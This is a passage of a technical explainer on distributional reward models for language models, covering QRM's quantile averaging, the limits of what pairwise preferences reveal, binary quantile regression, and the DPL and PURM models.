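In the second stage, Dorka freezes the regressions and trains a gating network, a neural network with three hidden layers that outputs one weight per attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The network's input is the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, so every response to a prompt gets the same weights. The network can give more weight to correctness when the prompt asks for help with a proof, and more to safety when it asks about explosives.

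Write g_m for the weight of attribute m and μ_m for the average of its 19 percentiles. The score of a response y to a prompt x is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_m g_m(x)\,\mu_m(x,y)$$

The gating network learns by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on these scores. Scores built from ratings between 0 and 1 can hardly differ by more than 1, and a difference of 1 gives only a 73% predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. ArmoRM therefore multiplies the difference by a learned factor β, which starts at 100. At that value, a difference of 0.02 gives 88%.

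Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock. One response gives full directions and has means of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. The other declines and has means of 0.2 and 1.0. If people choose the refusal, training moves weight from helpfulness to safety for prompts of this kind. The derivative of the loss shows which information it uses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_m}=-\beta\,(1-P)\,\bigl[\mu_m(x,y^+)-\mu_m(x,y^-)\bigr]$$

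Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and P is the probability the model gave to the choice people made. The formula uses only the attribute means, so the gating network would have learned exactly the same weights if Dorka had replaced every set of 19 percentiles with 19 copies of its mean.

The preferences affect the distribution indirectly in two ways. The weights learned from them determine how much each attribute contributes, so a prompt that puts more weight on a disputed attribute gets a wider final distribution. The frozen language model also learned its features from preferences, and those features affect which responses count as similar when the regressions pool their ratings.

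The preference data contain about a million pairs from ten datasets. More than a third of them (340,000) are from UltraFeedback, where each pair compares ratings that GPT-4 had already given. Much of the preference stage therefore reuses the rating data in a coarser form. The data also include comparisons that people made directly, such as 157,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

The gating network learns a single set of weights for each prompt, so it can't represent groups of judges with different priorities. If half the judges care only about helpfulness and half only about safety, the weights can only be a compromise between the two.

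### Averaging quantiles and mixing distributions

To get the final distribution, QRM averages the attributes' quantiles at each level τ, using the same weights:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau)$$

Dorka calls the result a mixture, but in statistics a mixture is something else. It averages the shares of judgments at or below each reward value r:

$$F_{\text{mixture}}(r)=\sum_m g_m\,F_m(r)$$

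To draw from a mixture, you pick an attribute at random, with probability g_m, and then draw a rating from that attribute's distribution. Suppose every judge rates the lock-picking directions 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the two weights are equal. Every helpfulness quantile is then 0.9 and every safety quantile is 0.1, so QRM's formula gives 0.5 at every quantile level, the same output as for a response that everyone rates 0.5 on both attributes. A mixture would give 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time.

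Averaging quantiles and mixing distributions also give different results when the ratings are spread out. If the ratings for two attributes are normally distributed with means of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation. The mixture has a standard deviation of 0.22. Moving the means to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the mixture's standard deviation to 0.41 but doesn't change the quantile average. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the components' means are and never exceeds the average of the components' variances. The variance of a mixture is that average plus the variance of the means.

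Both rules give the same mean if each attribute's 19 percentiles are treated as equally likely values. QRM averages across attributes and then across levels, while the mixture pools all 361 values, each with weight g_m/19, so both add up the same terms in a different order. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this mean, so preference data can't be used to choose between the rules. A developer could also replace QRM's output with a true mixture without retraining, by sorting the 361 weighted values and reading off new percentiles.

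### When averaging gives the right answer

The quantile average is exactly right under one set of assumptions. Suppose each judge's overall score for a response is a weighted sum of attribute ratings, with the same weights for everyone, and judges keep the same rank on every attribute. A judge at the 30th percentile for helpfulness is then also at the 30th percentile for safety, honesty and the rest. Write u for a judge's rank, from 0 to 1. The overall score of this judge is

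$$S(u)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(u)$$

QRM's formula is this sum at u = τ, which is the overall score of the judge at rank τ. Because the sum never falls as u rises, a share τ of judges have overall scores at or below that judge's.

The ratings might plausibly move together in this way if some judges are more generous than others. If they don't, the quantile average overstates the spread of the weighted sum, because perfectly matched ranks give the largest variance the individual distributions allow. With two equally weighted attributes that each have a standard deviation of 0.2, the overall score has a standard deviation of 0.2 if the ratings move together, 0.14 if they are independent and 0 if they move in exactly opposite directions. QRM gives 0.2 in all three cases, provided the two distributions have the same shape.

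QRM's training data doesn't show how most pairs of attributes vary together. Each example in the merged data has ratings from only one of the original datasets, as Wang and colleagues note, so the data doesn't show how a judge who found a HelpSteer response unhelpful would have rated its safety. Within HelpSteer, the same responses have ratings for all five attributes, so a researcher could check how those attributes vary together. QRM fits each attribute separately and doesn't use this information.

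Other fields have used quantile averaging for decades, mostly where differences between the distributions being combined are a nuisance. Psychologists, for example, used it to describe the typical shape of people's reaction time distributions. If one person usually responds in about 400 milliseconds and another in about 600, pooling their times produces two humps, even though each person's times have only one. Averaging the percentiles gives a single hump near 500. Roger Ratcliff formally described the method in 1979, and it is now often called vincentizing, according to the Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent*.

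In forecasting, the components are experts' distributions for one unknown quantity. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles produce distributions with the same mean, but the quantile average always has a lower variance. The quantile average also outperformed the probability average on forecasts of American growth and inflation, even when the probability average was already overconfident.

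Cooke's evidence instead favors an equally weighted mixture of experts' distributions over an average of their quantiles. In 49 studies, experts gave distributions for quantities whose true values the researchers knew. The quantile averages were too often narrow and wrong, and a test at the 5% level rejected their accuracy in 28 studies, compared with only two for the mixture.

Neither result carries over directly to QRM. Forecasters who disagree about next year's inflation are estimating the same number and can't all be right, so averaging away some of their differences makes sense. Helpfulness and safety are separate qualities, and a response can truly be high on one and low on the other.

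### Which peaks survive

Dorka motivates QRM partly by its ability to represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. The combination rule allows this for conflicts within an attribute but not between attributes. The table shows four cases with equal weights on helpfulness and safety. The second column assumes that every judge also weights them equally.

| Judges' ratings | Judges' overall scores | QRM's quantile average | Mixture |
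|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Half give 0.9 for both, half give 0.1 for both | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Half give 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, half the reverse | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Half give 0.9 for helpfulness, half 0.1; all give 0.5 for safety | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 |

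Every distribution in the table has a mean of 0.5, so the preference loss is the same for all of them.

In the first row, the conflict between the attributes disappears, so QRM's risk-averse training, which penalises a wide spread of rewards, would have no effect on such a response. In the third row, QRM produces two peaks even though all judges have the same overall score. It matches judges by rank, so it combines the low helpfulness ratings with the low safety ratings even though they come from different people. A peak in QRM's output can therefore be an artefact of this matching rule.

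Peaks within an attribute survive because the rule adds up the slopes of the quantile functions. Since density is the inverse of that slope, this gives

$$\frac{1}{f_{\text{avg}}}=\sum_m \frac{g_m}{f_m}$$

with every density taken at the same level τ. Cooke describes this as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smallest value. If judges leave a gap in one attribute, the density there is close to zero, and the combined density is low at that level too, whatever the other attributes look like.

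A gap in one attribute's distribution is multiplied by that attribute's weight in the final distribution. If helpfulness ratings jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at the median, a weight of 0.5 reduces the jump to 0.3. With 19 equally weighted attributes, it is about 0.03, which is hard to tell from the ordinary step between neighbouring percentiles. The original QRM can therefore represent a split over one attribute, but the split will be easy to see only if the gating network gives that attribute a large share of the weight.

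A mixture would keep the conflict in the first row, but it would treat a rating of 0.5 as equally good on every attribute. The datasets use different scales and different judges, and HelpSteer's complexity rating doesn't measure quality. If judges typically give 0.9 for coherence and 0.4 for complexity, a mixture would have two peaks for almost every response, even without a conflict. The quantile average avoids this because a scale with typically higher ratings only shifts the final distribution.

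The choice between a weighted sum and a mixture also depends on what the weights mean. A weighted sum is suitable if a weight of 0.3 on safety means that every judge gives safety 30% of the weight, while a mixture is suitable if it means that 30% of judges care only about safety. QRM's training doesn't distinguish between these meanings, so it is more cautious to read each attribute's percentiles separately before combining them.

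### Later versions

Dorka has since released three more versions of QRM, built on reward models from the developer Skywork. They use the same architecture but different data.

| Version | Frozen model | Rated attributes | Preferences for the gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama-3 8B | 19 | Ten datasets, about a million pairs |
| Llama-3.1 | Skywork, Llama-3.1 8B | 19 | Skywork 80K, first version |
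| Llama-3.1 v2 | Skywork, Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | Skywork 80K, second version |
| Gemma | Skywork, Gemma-2 27B | 5 | Skywork 80K, second version |

Dorka notes that the second version of Skywork's preference data is decontaminated, meaning that its makers removed material overlapping with test sets. Wang and colleagues used the v2 and Gemma versions of QRM when they compared it with their diffusion reward model in 2026.

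The larger change is in the ratings, where the last two versions keep only HelpSteer's five attributes. For the Gemma version, Dorka gives the source as HelpSteer2, a successor that people also rated. This change removes GPT-4's ratings from the percentiles, so it is more reasonable to read the percentiles as describing human judgments. It also removes the separate safety attribute, so a split over safety as such can no longer be seen. With only five attributes, each can have a larger weight, which makes a split within an attribute easier to see.

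The released code for both five-attribute versions still combines the attributes' quantiles level by level, but it takes the mean of the weighted values where the formula takes their sum. The percentiles it returns are therefore a fifth of the intended size, while the single score is not divided. For example, a response with a score of 0.6 has percentiles that average 0.12. The shape of the distribution is unaffected, but anyone who subtracts a multiple of the spread from the score first needs to multiply the percentiles by five.

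## What do pairwise preferences reveal about a reward distribution, and what do they leave open?

QRM learns its percentiles from ratings, but many datasets contain only preferences. Methods such as DPL try to learn whole reward distributions from preferences alone, and how far they can succeed depends on what a comparison reveals about latent utilities.

Write U_a for the latent utility of response a to a randomly chosen judge. If judges always pick the response they value more, then

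$$P(a \succ b) = P(U_a > U_b)$$

with ties counting as half a win. Given enough labels, a developer can measure the left side, the win rate, very precisely. The right side depends on two whole distributions and on how they are linked, and very different distributions can give the same win rate.

### One win rate fits many shapes

Suppose every judge values response B at 5. Response A is worth 2 to half the judges and 8 to the rest, so it beats B half the time. Response C, whose values are spread evenly from 4 to 6, also beats B half the time. Comparisons with B therefore can't distinguish A's two-peaked distribution from C's flat, narrow one.

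A response's win rate against an opponent that everyone values at 5 is the share of the response's reward distribution above 5, which gives one point on its cumulative curve. An opponent that everyone values at 7 would distinguish A from C, since A would still win half the time and C would never win. Anchors, which are reference responses of known value, are based on this idea. In an ordinary dataset, the opponents' values are unknown, and judges also disagree about them.

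A 50% win rate can occur even when judges' tastes don't differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study judges who may lean one way, answer partly at random, or have no preference and toss a coin because they must choose. Anonymous labels determine only the average direction. An even split could mean that everyone answers at random, that half the judges always choose A and half always choose B, or that everyone is indifferent.

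Asking each judge to compare the same pair twice separates lasting disagreement between judges from inconsistency in each judge's own answers. Suppose 70% of labels favour A over B. Two labels from different judges then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If two labels from the same judge also differ 42% of the time, the judges have no lasting disagreement. If a judge's two labels never differ, all of the disagreement is lasting. Repeated labels can't distinguish indifference from random answering, though, so judges also need the option to abstain.

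Saravanan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, using a rule that chose between treating disagreement as noise, personalising the response and asking for more information. With anonymous labels alone, the rule did little better than chance. It made all three choices reliably only when it had both repeats and abstentions. They suggest collecting repeats for only a small calibration subset to keep the cost down.

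### Stretching the scale can create peaks

A judge who values response A above response B still does so if we apply the same increasing function to both values, but the function can change the shape of the distribution of values. For example, if the judges' values for a response are spread evenly from 0 to 10, we can squeeze the range from 0 to 4 into 0 to 1, stretch 4 to 6 into 1 to 9, and squeeze 6 to 10 into 9 to 10. Then 40% of judges are between 0 and 1, 40% are between 9 and 10, and only 20% are between 1 and 9. The distribution now has two clusters, one at each end, each with sixteen times the density of the middle.

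Applying the same increasing function to every reward leaves each judge's preferences unchanged, but it can create clusters in the reward distribution, and reversing the function removes them. A peak in a distribution learned from comparisons therefore depends partly on the scale that the model assumes. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes a scale on which a response whose reward is higher by 1 always has a 73% chance of being preferred.

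Quantiles behave better than peaks here. For an increasing function h,

$$Q_\tau[h(U)] = h\bigl(Q_\tau[U]\bigr)$$

a property that Alejo and Montes-Rojas (2021), in *Quantile Regression under Limited Dependent Variable*, use to handle incompletely observed data. If A's 0.25 quantile is above B's, it stays above B's after any common stretching. The numbers change, but their order doesn't.

Transforming rewards with an increasing function can change which of two options has the higher mean. Suppose A is worth 5 to every judge, while B is worth 2 to half the judges and 9 to the rest. B has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5, but after taking the square root of each reward, A has the higher mean, 2.24 against 2.21. B's 0.25 quantile is below A's on both scales.

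All of this assumes that every judge's values go through the same function. Each judge could have a different increasing function without changing any choice, because judges compare only their own values. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that adding the same amount to all of a judge's utilities changes no choice, even if the amount is random. If half the judges added 6 to every value, the reward distribution for a response that everyone had valued at 2 would have peaks at 2 and 8. Ratings might show this change, but the judges' preferences would stay the same.

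Adding a constant to all of one judge's values leaves that judge's preferences unchanged but can reverse the order of quantiles across judges. Suppose one judge values A at 1 and B at 2, while another values A at 4 and B at 3. The lowest value is 1 for A and 2 for B, so B looks safer. Adding 10 to both of the first judge's values makes the lowest value 4 for A and 3 for B, so A looks safer. Comparing two responses' 5th percentiles therefore requires an assumption about how to line up different people's scales, and a developer who wants to penalise low percentiles relies on that assumption.

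### One judge values both responses

Suppose half the judges value A at 10 and B at 9, and the other half value A at 1 and B at 0. Every judge prefers A, but a model that draws the two values independently will sometimes compare a 1 for A with a 9 for B, even though no judge holds that pair of values, so it predicts that A wins only 75% of the time.

The same two distributions can also give a win rate of 50%, if half the judges value A at 10 and B at 0, and the other half value A at 1 and B at 9. So even a developer who knew both reward distributions exactly couldn't predict how often A would win without also knowing which values for A and B come from the same judge.

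DPL draws the two values independently. In its version with normal distributions, the probability that a beats b is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where μ and s are the means and standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If judges' values for the two responses have a correlation of ρ, the variance under the square root should be s_a² + s_b² − 2ρs_a s_b. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.75, the true variance of the difference is a quarter of the model's figure. A model that gets the win rates right will then learn standard deviations half as large as the true ones, relative to the gaps between the means.

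If the correlation arises only because some judges are generous and others are strict, this isn't a great loss, because the model leaves out only the part of the spread that is the same for every response. It matters more when correlations differ from pair to pair. For example, people who like one long, technical answer probably like another, but they may be less keen on a short joke.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that comparisons can't reveal these correlations, even if all utilities are jointly normal. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit any given set of win rates, even after a convention fixes the overall shift and scale. In the simplest case, all responses have equal means, so every win rate is 50% whatever the correlations are.

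Pairwise win rates can't distinguish a compromise response from a polarising one. For example, in one population, half the judges rank three responses B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In another, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise win rate is 50% in both populations, but A is everyone's second choice in the first, while in the second it is the favourite of half the judges and the last choice of the other half.

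Asking judges to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations, since nobody in the first would choose A and half of the second would. For jointly normal utilities, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and correlations up to the same shift and scale. They also give an efficient estimator and report that it improved predictions of individual preferences on real datasets. Asking for best-of-three choices seems a modest change to how developers collect data, though they still don't show how generous a judge is.

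### Bradley–Terry training ranks by average win rate

A standard reward model reduces the win rates to one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair appears equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average win rate against the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

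The proof uses the slope of the training loss, which is zero at the minimum. Leaving out regularisation, this gives for each response a

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

The fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. The average win rate the model predicts for a response a rises with its score r(a), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

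An example from the same paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 60% of judges value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of judges, including everyone who likes A, and at 1 by the rest. All judges value C at 2.

| Response | Mean utility | Win rates | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
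| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest mean, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Bradley–Terry model still scores B above A because B beats C so reliably. Even with unlimited data, the model predicts that A beats B about 46% of the time, while the true figure is 60%.

In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered responses from 0 to 1. Response a had utility a if a was below 0.8, and otherwise had utility 2a or 0 with equal probability. The mean utility is a throughout, but the average win rate drops from 90% just below 0.8 to 45% just above it. Standard training learned scores that closely followed the win rates rather than the means.

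The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the pool. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a 2025 paper on voting rules for language models, gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

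The three who like blue could also win by misreporting. If they claimed to rank green above red, the points would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges who want to influence a reward model have the same incentive.

A response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across judges, where each judge ranks all the responses by their own values. It therefore doesn't depend on how each judge stretches their scale, but the size of a gain or loss affects it only through the number of other responses that lie in between.

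*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar failure with three questions in place of three judges. One answering strategy is best on two questions and worst on the third, for a total utility of 2. Another is second on all three, but it can have the highest total if it is almost as good as the best each time. Borda count still chooses the first strategy.

Standard training ranks responses by mean utility when the variation around the mean is independent and has the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. One example is normal error with the same standard deviation for every response. But in this case every response has the same spread, so there is little reason to learn reward distributions.

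### Comparisons can't always rank the means

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method, including Bradley–Terry, can always recover the order of mean rewards from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose every judge values response A at 0. In one world, half the judges value response B at 3 and the rest at −1, so its mean is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and the rest at −3, so its mean is −1. B wins half the time in both worlds, so any method that always gives the same output for the same data must rank the two responses the same way in both, and it will be wrong in at least one.

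The win rate can contain some information about preference strength, because judges make mistakes and probably make fewer when they care more. But it still doesn't determine which option has the higher mean utility. Suppose each judge chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own utilities. If 80% of judges gain 1 from choosing B over A and 20% lose 10, B wins 58% of the time and its mean is 1.2 below A's. If every judge gains 0.34, B also wins 58% of the time, but its mean is above A's.

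*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the impossibility result to this setting. With at least two responses, two types of user and choice probabilities that vary continuously with utility, no method can learn to rank responses by average reward without information about the annotators. Recording which annotator gave each label, even under a pseudonym, therefore adds useful information that the label alone lacks.

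### What comparison data do contain

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the dataset rather than from utilities. They show that the preference information in comparison data is the win rate for each compared pair, given the prompt, and they call this the conditional preference distribution. These data therefore cannot distinguish between two theories about judges that imply the same win rates.

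They also give an exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model to fit: each response must have a positive number h such that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds for A over C must then equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. In the table above, the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C, so they should be 13.5 for A over C, but they are 1.5.

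Most judges consider B much better than C, yet A does equally well against both, as we would expect if most judges either love A or hate it. DPL can use such patterns to infer that some responses have a wider spread of rewards than others. But the inference depends on its assumptions about shape and independence, because an intermediate win rate can also come from judges who answer at random.

The Bradley–Terry model fits if the process that produces the data draws the preferred and rejected responses for each prompt independently. A dataset in which someone wrote each preferred response by editing the rejected one strongly violates this condition, so the model may fit it badly.

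If the model doesn't fit, training finds the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this approximation minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing which pairs people compare can therefore change the scores, even if nobody's preferences change.

In an experiment with 16 synthetic items, the win rates were altered so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit them exactly, but the best-fitting one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to those of the best-fitting model. The predicted win rates were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the model did fit, and more data can't remove error that comes from the form of the model.

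With limited data, a reward model's accuracy also depends on whether the training comparisons cover the differences it will later judge. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF separated responses by wider margins than the one trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences, but HH-RLHF's comparisons covered the test differences less well. The HH-RLHF model reached 74% accuracy, compared with 78% for the SHP model and 82% for the model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data.

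### The pinball loss on 0/1 labels

If each preference is coded as 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, minimising the pinball loss on these labels estimates quantiles of the label, not of the reward. For example, if the first response wins 70% of the time, the label's quantile is 0 at levels up to 0.30 and 1 above that.

The 19 numbers show only that the win rate is about 70%. They also appear to have two peaks, at 0 and 1, for every pair that isn't nearly unanimous, even when each response's reward distribution has only one.

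Economists often want to study a hidden quantity through yes-or-no decisions, so they have a better method for this kind of data, now called binary quantile regression. *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice* (Manski, 1975) introduced the method for the median, and *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (Manski, 1985) extended it to other quantiles.

For reward models, the hidden quantity would be the difference D = U_a − U_b. A label shows only whether D is positive. Applying a nondecreasing function to a variable applies the same function to its quantiles, so the τ-quantile of the label is 1 when the τ-quantile of D is positive and 0 when it is negative. The τ-quantile of D is therefore positive if a's win rate is above 1 − τ. For example, the 0.9-quantile is positive if more than 10% of judges prefer a.

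The method predicts the quantile of D as a weighted sum of features x, such as differences between the two responses in length or tone. It then applies the pinball loss to the predicted sign. As Alejo and Montes-Rojas show, this is the same as choosing the weights b to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i-(1-\tau)\bigr]\;\mathbf{1}[x_i^\top b\ge 0]$$

where y_i is the label and the last term is 1 if the predicted quantile is at least zero. At τ = 0.5, the method simply looks for the weights that predict the most labels correctly. At τ = 0.9, predicting a positive sign earns 0.9 if the first response won and costs 0.1 if it lost, so it pays to predict a positive sign even for most underdogs.

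Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method doesn't assume a particular distribution for the random part of the choice, and it lets the spread of D vary with the features. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (Volgushev, 2013) estimates the win rate as the share of quantile levels at which the predicted quantile is positive. For example, if the predicted quantile is positive at 13 of 19 levels, the predicted win rate is 68%.

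Distances are harder to recover. Doubling all the weights doesn't change any sign, so the data can't determine their overall size. A common solution is to set the weight of one feature to 1 or −1 and measure everything else in units of that feature's effect. Volgushev warns that the results are then no longer ordinary quantile regression coefficients, because the unit can differ between quantile levels. The steps between successive quantiles can therefore show where the distribution has peaks only if the chosen feature has the same effect at every level.

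### Slow convergence and a smoother alternative

Maximum score estimates also improve slowly as data accumulate. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) derives a general result showing that the error of Manski's estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. The rate for most standard estimators is n^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many comparisons with Manski's estimator, instead of 100 times as many.

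A rough argument explains the cube root. Only comparisons near the boundary between positive and negative predictions affect the choice of weights. If the weights are wrong by a small amount δ, about a share δ of the comparisons get the wrong sign. Each of these increases the loss by only about δ on average, because the win rate near the boundary is close to 1 − τ, so the error raises the expected loss by about δ². Chance variation in the average loss from these comparisons is about √(δ/n). The error is detectable only when δ² is larger than √(δ/n), so δ must be larger than about n^(−1/3).

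The objective is also hard to optimise because it jumps when a prediction changes sign and is flat in between. Its gradient is almost always zero, so an ordinary neural network couldn't learn from it.

*A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) replaces the jump with a smooth curve that becomes steeper as the sample grows. The error then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), and the rate can get arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2) if the underlying distributions are smooth enough. At n^(−2/5), reducing the error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data. The smoothed estimates also follow a normal distribution in large samples, so researchers can calculate error bars. The method requires somewhat stronger assumptions than Manski's.

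Volgushev also found that with binary labels, the errors at neighbouring quantile levels become independent in large samples, because each level depends on comparisons near its own boundary. In ordinary quantile regression with numerical ratings, these errors tend to go in the same direction. Their independence under binary labels makes the steps between neighbouring quantiles especially noisy, so false peaks in the estimated distribution are more likely.

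### A quantile of a difference is not a difference of quantiles

Even perfect estimates from binary quantile regression would describe the difference between two responses' utilities, not the reward distribution of either response. Suppose the utilities of responses A and B are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Their 0.9 quantiles are both 1.28, so the difference between the quantiles is 0. But the difference between the utilities has a standard deviation of √2, so its 0.9 quantile is 1.81.

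The answer also depends on the correlation between the two utilities, even when each response's reward distribution stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the 0.9 quantile of the difference falls to 1.28. If every judge gives both responses the same value, it falls to 0.

This rules out a reward model that gives each response its own 0.9 quantile q and treats q(a) − q(b) as the 0.9 quantile of the difference U_a − U_b. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of q(a) − q(b), but the 0.9 quantile of U_b − U_a is minus the 0.1 quantile of U_a − U_b. The model could therefore be correct for both orderings only if the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of U_a − U_b were equal, which would require at least 80% of judges to see exactly the same gap between the two responses.

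## How can several peaks be recovered from pairwise preferences?

Win rates alone don't determine the shape of a reward distribution, so a method needs further assumptions or data to find two peaks. DPL assumes that a judge's values for two responses are independent. Other methods compare responses with references of known value, or track which labels came from the same judge. The model must also output a distribution that can have two peaks, which rules out a bell curve.

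### DPL with fixed bins

Siththaranjan and colleagues built DPL in two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution. The categorical version gives it a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so it can put half the probability at each end and none in the middle. If p_i(a) is the probability that response a has the i-th value, the predicted chance that judges prefer a to b is

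$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

This is the chance that a value drawn for a exceeds a value drawn independently for b, with ties counting as half a win. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as the Bradley–Terry model.

To see how two peaks can form, suppose the pool contains eight undisputed responses, each entirely in a different bin from 2 to 9, and a disputed response beats each of them half the time. The disputed response's predicted win rate against the opponent in bin j is its probability above bin j plus half its probability in bin j. This equals 50% for all eight opponents only if the disputed response has half its probability in bin 1, half in bin 10 and none in between.

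The formula uses the order of the bins but not the distances between them, so relabelling the top bin from 1 to 100 wouldn't change any prediction. A gap in this model therefore means only that some judges place the response below a group of other responses, some place it above them, and few place it among them.

In the synthetic test with responses numbered from 0 to 1, those above 0.8 are disputed and worth either 0 or twice their number. Each of them beats every undisputed response half the time, as in the example with ten bins, so two peaks fit the data better than one. But Siththaranjan and colleagues report only that DPL "accurately outputs high-variance distributions" for these responses. This supports the claim that DPL can find disputed responses, but a single wide hump also has a high variance, so it doesn't establish that DPL recovers their two peaks.

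The test also violates DPL's independence assumption. The same hidden variable decides the utility of both responses in a comparison, so two disputed responses are either both high or both worth 0. The one with the higher number wins 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if the utilities were drawn independently. This hardly matters here because only one pair in 25 contains two disputed responses. It would matter more in a dataset where most responses divide people in the same way.

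To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues give the categorical model a bonus for high entropy, that is, for spreading its probability over many bins. At the weight they use, an even spread over ten bins lowers the loss by 0.16 compared with two equal peaks. The preference data can outweigh this bonus, but it tends to fill in the gaps between peaks and make undisputed responses look more disputed than they are.

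Real preference data also have far fewer comparisons per response than the synthetic data. HH-RLHF has two responses per conversation, so each response has one opponent and usually one label. The categorical model can therefore learn a distribution's shape only by pooling responses that its network treats as similar. The undisputed opponents that revealed the gap in the example would have to come from other conversations.

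### What a bell curve does with divided judges

The mean-and-variance version of DPL can fit the synthetic data only by giving disputed responses a very large standard deviation. Suppose it places the undisputed responses at their true values, between 0 and 0.8. To predict win rates between 45% and 55% against all of them, it must give a disputed response a mean of about 0.4 and a standard deviation of at least 3.2, four times the width of that range. The predicted distribution then peaks near 0.4, a value nobody assigns.

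The two versions also give different estimates of how much of the variation comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure this with r², the share of the total variance in utility that lies between responses rather than within them. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, r² was 0.89 for the normal version and 0.63 for the categorical one, which puts hidden context at 11% and 37% of the variance for the same labels. In both versions, r² fell when helpfulness and harmlessness labels were mixed (to 0.53 and 0.41), so comparing r² between datasets is safer than taking any one value literally.

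Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, also give each response a normal distribution, so their model (PURM) has one peak by construction. It differs from DPL in how judges choose. In DPL, the response with the higher drawn value always wins. In PURM, the drawn values go into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the lower one can still win:

$$P(a\succ b)=\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\;\mathcal N\!\left(z;\ \mu_a-\mu_b,\ \sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2\right)dz$$

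Here z is the difference between the two rewards. The integral has no simple closed form, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by drawing random values of z.

In practice, preference data barely determine the spread of PURM's reward distributions. The Bradley–Terry formula has a fixed unit, so doubling all the means and standard deviations does change PURM's predictions. But if one PURM model gives every response a standard deviation of 0, and another doubles all the means and gives every response a standard deviation of 2, their predicted win rates never differ by more than about one percentage point. This is because averaging the Bradley–Terry curve over a normal distribution produces a wider curve of nearly the same shape.

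Sun and colleagues found that a larger standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean more uncertainty, because its size matters only relative to the gaps between means. They therefore measure a response's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. This measure has the advantage of staying the same when every mean and standard deviation is doubled. But a response of average quality overlaps with more of the others than an excellent one does, so it gets a higher uncertainty even if judges agree about both equally.

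### References of known value

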